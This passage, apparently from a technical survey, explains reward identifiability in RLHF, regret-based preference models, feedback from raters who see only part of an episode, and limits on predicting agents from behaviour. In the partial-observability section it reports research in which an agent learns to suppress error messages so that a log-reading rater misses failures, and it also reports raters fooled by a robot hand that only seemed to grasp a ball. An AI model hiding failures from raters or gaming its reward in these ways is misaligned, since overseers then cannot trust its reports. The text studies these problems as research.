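Some environments leave rewards undetermined by design. If every episode starts at the front door and ends in the garden, a bonus for entering the study and an equal penalty for leaving it never change the episode's total reward, like the neighbourhood penalty and bonus in the Google Maps example. The ambiguity between the kitchen and the hall is harmless as long as every route includes both rooms equally often, but it matters once a builder adds a door that lets her reach the kitchen without crossing the hall.

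In the meantime, a program still needs some estimate. Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which splits the 5 almost evenly. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes a shortcut that assumes every step contributes equally to the return. This also gives 2.5 for each room, but it makes poor use of further data. One episode of each kind is enough to show that the true rewards are 3 for the kitchen and 2 for the hall. The shortcut instead credits each step with 2.5 in the first episode and 2.67 in the second, which gives averages over visits of 2.61 for the kitchen and 2.58 for the hall.

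### Summed reward or regret

An observer can also ask which of two short segments of behaviour is better. Most methods assume that people compare the sums of the rewards within the segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which here means how much return a segment's actions give up relative to the best available actions. If every action has a certain outcome,

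regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 per step. Two steps towards the destination leave it three steps away, so their regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, so their regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so a judge who compares total reward is indifferent between them. A Boltzmann-rational judge who compares regret with β = 1 prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

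Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret judgements, covering every pair of segments of a given length, identify the optimal policies. Segments made up only of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. This holds even if the judge never makes a mistake.

The result is about policies, though. Regret only compares actions within the same state, so one number per state in the rewards remains undetermined, just as it does when the policy is fully known.

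Judgements of summed reward can fail to identify even the optimal policies, partly because the judge may make no errors. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. A judge who never errs ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so her answers don't show whether to gamble. A judge who compares regret would approve of the gamble with a prize of 11 even when it lost.

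Noise doesn't help when episodes can end at different times. Adding 2 to every reward raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so no judgement changes. But the van now gains 1 per step, so it does best by never arriving. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a follow-up study, found that adding more segment pairs reduced this problem and led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

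A third difficulty is that the discount factor doesn't affect judgements of single steps, so an observer cannot learn it from them. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of RLHF, in training language models, rely on such one-step segments.

To test how people judge, an experiment had paid volunteers learn to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Excluding people who misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave, so even the better model was often unsure or wrong.

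The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model when trained on about 90 judgements or fewer, but both always came close to the optimum with 180 or more. The volunteers had also practised the task, which matters because someone who doesn't know what good behaviour looks like cannot judge how far a segment falls short of it.

Mistaking regret for summed reward gives misleading numbers but can still produce good behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a proof that the fitted reward then measures how far each action falls short of the best one. If a van's true reward is −1 for every step, a step towards its destination would score 0 and a step away −2. A van trained on these scores would drive well, but the reward of −1 per step could not be read from them.

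### Raters who see only part of an episode

*When Your AIs Deceive You* examines RLHF when the rater cannot see everything the agent did. In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. Because ordinary RLHF doesn't account for what the rater missed, it can teach the agent to hide failures.

An observer who knew what the rater believes on reading each log could do better. Her judgement of a log depends on the average return of the episodes that she thinks could have produced it. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the hiding command. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent used it, her judgements reveal only

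0.9 × return without the command + 0.1 × return with it.

If this average is 5, both returns could be 5, or they could be 0 and 50. An agent trained on returns of 0 and 50 would always use the command.

By the general theorem, the judgements determine the returns up to a constant and a set of undetectable changes. These are the changes that average to zero under each of the rater's beliefs and that some reward function could produce. In another example, the agent can choose a detailed log that the rater would rather not read. One change to the returns averages to zero under each of her beliefs, but no rule that gives each state a fixed reward could produce it. This removes the ambiguity, but only because the observer assumes that returns are sums of state rewards.

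In four small simulations, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, and ordinary training never did. One of the three successes was luck, because the theory left the returns ambiguous there. When there is no ambiguity, slightly wrong assumptions about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, so they are less dangerous than a slightly wrong discount factor.

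Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible episode, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs through a list of features. They mention an experiment in which raters approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that the raters value holding the ball.

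Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. If she always believes that two features occur together, but they can occur separately, her judgements determine only the sum of their values, as with the kitchen and the hall.

### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

Now suppose that the observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each one and the utility that followed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well such an observer can predict the agent's decisions in a new environment. They make these assumptions:

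- The agent behaves as if it had a causal world model, a set of rules for how each quantity depends on others and on unobserved factors.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model.
- It is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it.
- Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the observer has unlimited data in which the agent sometimes makes each possible decision.

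In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the agent nor the observer can tell apart, and blood pressure is either high or low. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure high. The table shows who recovers with A and with B:

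| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | No drug: A / B | Drug, first model: A / B | Drug, second model: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| 2 | Low | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | Low | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | High | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | Low | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

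Both models fit everything the observer has recorded, and an agent with either model would choose B for patients who don't take the drug. For patients who do, an agent with the first model would choose B and an agent with the second would choose A. The observer knows exactly what the agent is trying to achieve but not what it believes the drug will do. Even an observer who fully understood the medicine could not tell which model the agent has, because the agent may have learned a false model that fits its experience.

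The record still limits what the agent can believe. The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already high. All of them recover with B and half of them with A. The other 60% might all recover under the drug, or none of them might:

| Treatment | Lowest possible recovery rate | Highest possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The agent may therefore believe that B's advantage over A is as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1.

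To rule out A, the observer needs B's lowest rate to exceed A's highest. If a share p of patients already had high blood pressure, and q_A and q_B are their recovery rates, the condition is

p × q_B > p × q_A + (1 − p).

With the rates in the example, p would have to be above two thirds. Even if everyone with high blood pressure recovered with B and nobody did with A, p would have to be above one half. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are tight, so whenever the condition fails, there are two models that fit the record but differ in which decision is better.

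Predictions for one kind of patient are harder, because the change may affect who belongs to that kind. For decision d, circumstances c and a change that sets a variable to z, the lowest expected utility is

E[Y | c, z] × P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)),

with all terms measured under d in the original environment. The highest has an extra 1 − P(z) in the numerator. Suppose that 20% of all patients have both high blood pressure and a fever, and that they all recover with B. The drug might give a fever to all of the 60% whose blood pressure it changes, and none of them might recover. The lowest recovery rate among patients with a fever is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

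### Weaker assumptions and more environments

The paper also calculates how the limits change when some of the assumptions are weaker or the change in the environment is less clear. A positive number in the table would allow the observer to rule out one of the treatments:

| Situation | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
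| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of a new population has high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling. Calculating it exactly gives −0.6 and −0.9, a slightly wider range.

The proxy case matters most for inferring utilities, because the recorded reward may differ from what the agent values. The calculation assumes that the agent counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, but it assumes nothing about how the agent views patients who don't recover. Raising the 90% to 100% would therefore still give −0.6 for B, worse than the original −0.4. If nothing connects the proxy to recovery, both limits fall to −1.

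An agent may also ignore small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than the smallest difference the agent acts on.

Causal knowledge narrows the range. If the agent knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already had high blood pressure show how everyone would respond to the drug. Their recovery rates are 100% for B and 50% for A, so the observer could predict that the agent will choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten even under a weaker assumption of this kind, which need hold only after accounting for another recorded variable.

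Watching the agent in more environments where it is grounded also helps, because the observer can use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. But if the agent learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, however much data they have from the original environment.

An agent's choices across varied enough situations can reveal its beliefs. Suppose it treats a group of patients, knowing what share of them take the drug but not which ones. Under the second model, B's advantage is 0.2 without the drug and −0.4 with it, so the agent switches to A once more than a third of the group takes the drug. If it believed that B's advantage with the drug was −0.1, it would switch at two thirds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a general theorem by Richens and Everitt. For almost all environments that meet their conditions, an agent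 that responds optimally to every local change of this kind reveals the causal structure that matters for its utility. Nearly optimal responses reveal an approximate version of that structure.

Few records contain that much variety. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that a model reconstructed from behaviour may explain the agent's actions without matching how the world works. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also don't account for feedback loops, sampling error or fixed rules such as never harming a patient. The bounds don't use what the agent says it would do, since its statements may not match its actions.

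### States that no labelled episode visits

Suppose the observer now knows that the kitchen is worth 3 and the hall 2, but no labelled episode includes the attic. Any reward for the attic fits the data. A regression with a separate weight for each room and a penalty on large weights predicts 0. A predictor that falls back on the average reward of the known rooms predicts 2.5. If the hall is at 18°C, the kitchen at 22°C and the attic at 30°C, a straight line fitted to reward against temperature for the two known rooms predicts 5.

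The prediction also affects what the observer learns next. A helper that expects 5 will take her to the attic and find out from her score whether it was right. One that expects 0 may never take her there, and so never discover its mistake. One of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms addresses this by adding a bonus for policies whose returns are still uncertain, but an observer with a fixed set of records can't use this method because it can't choose new episodes.

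Large reward models have built-in assumptions too, because developers usually start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

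The pattern held across the ten models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The original language models already differed in the same way, and the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" in those models generally grew with model size. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, and found the difference surprisingly durable.
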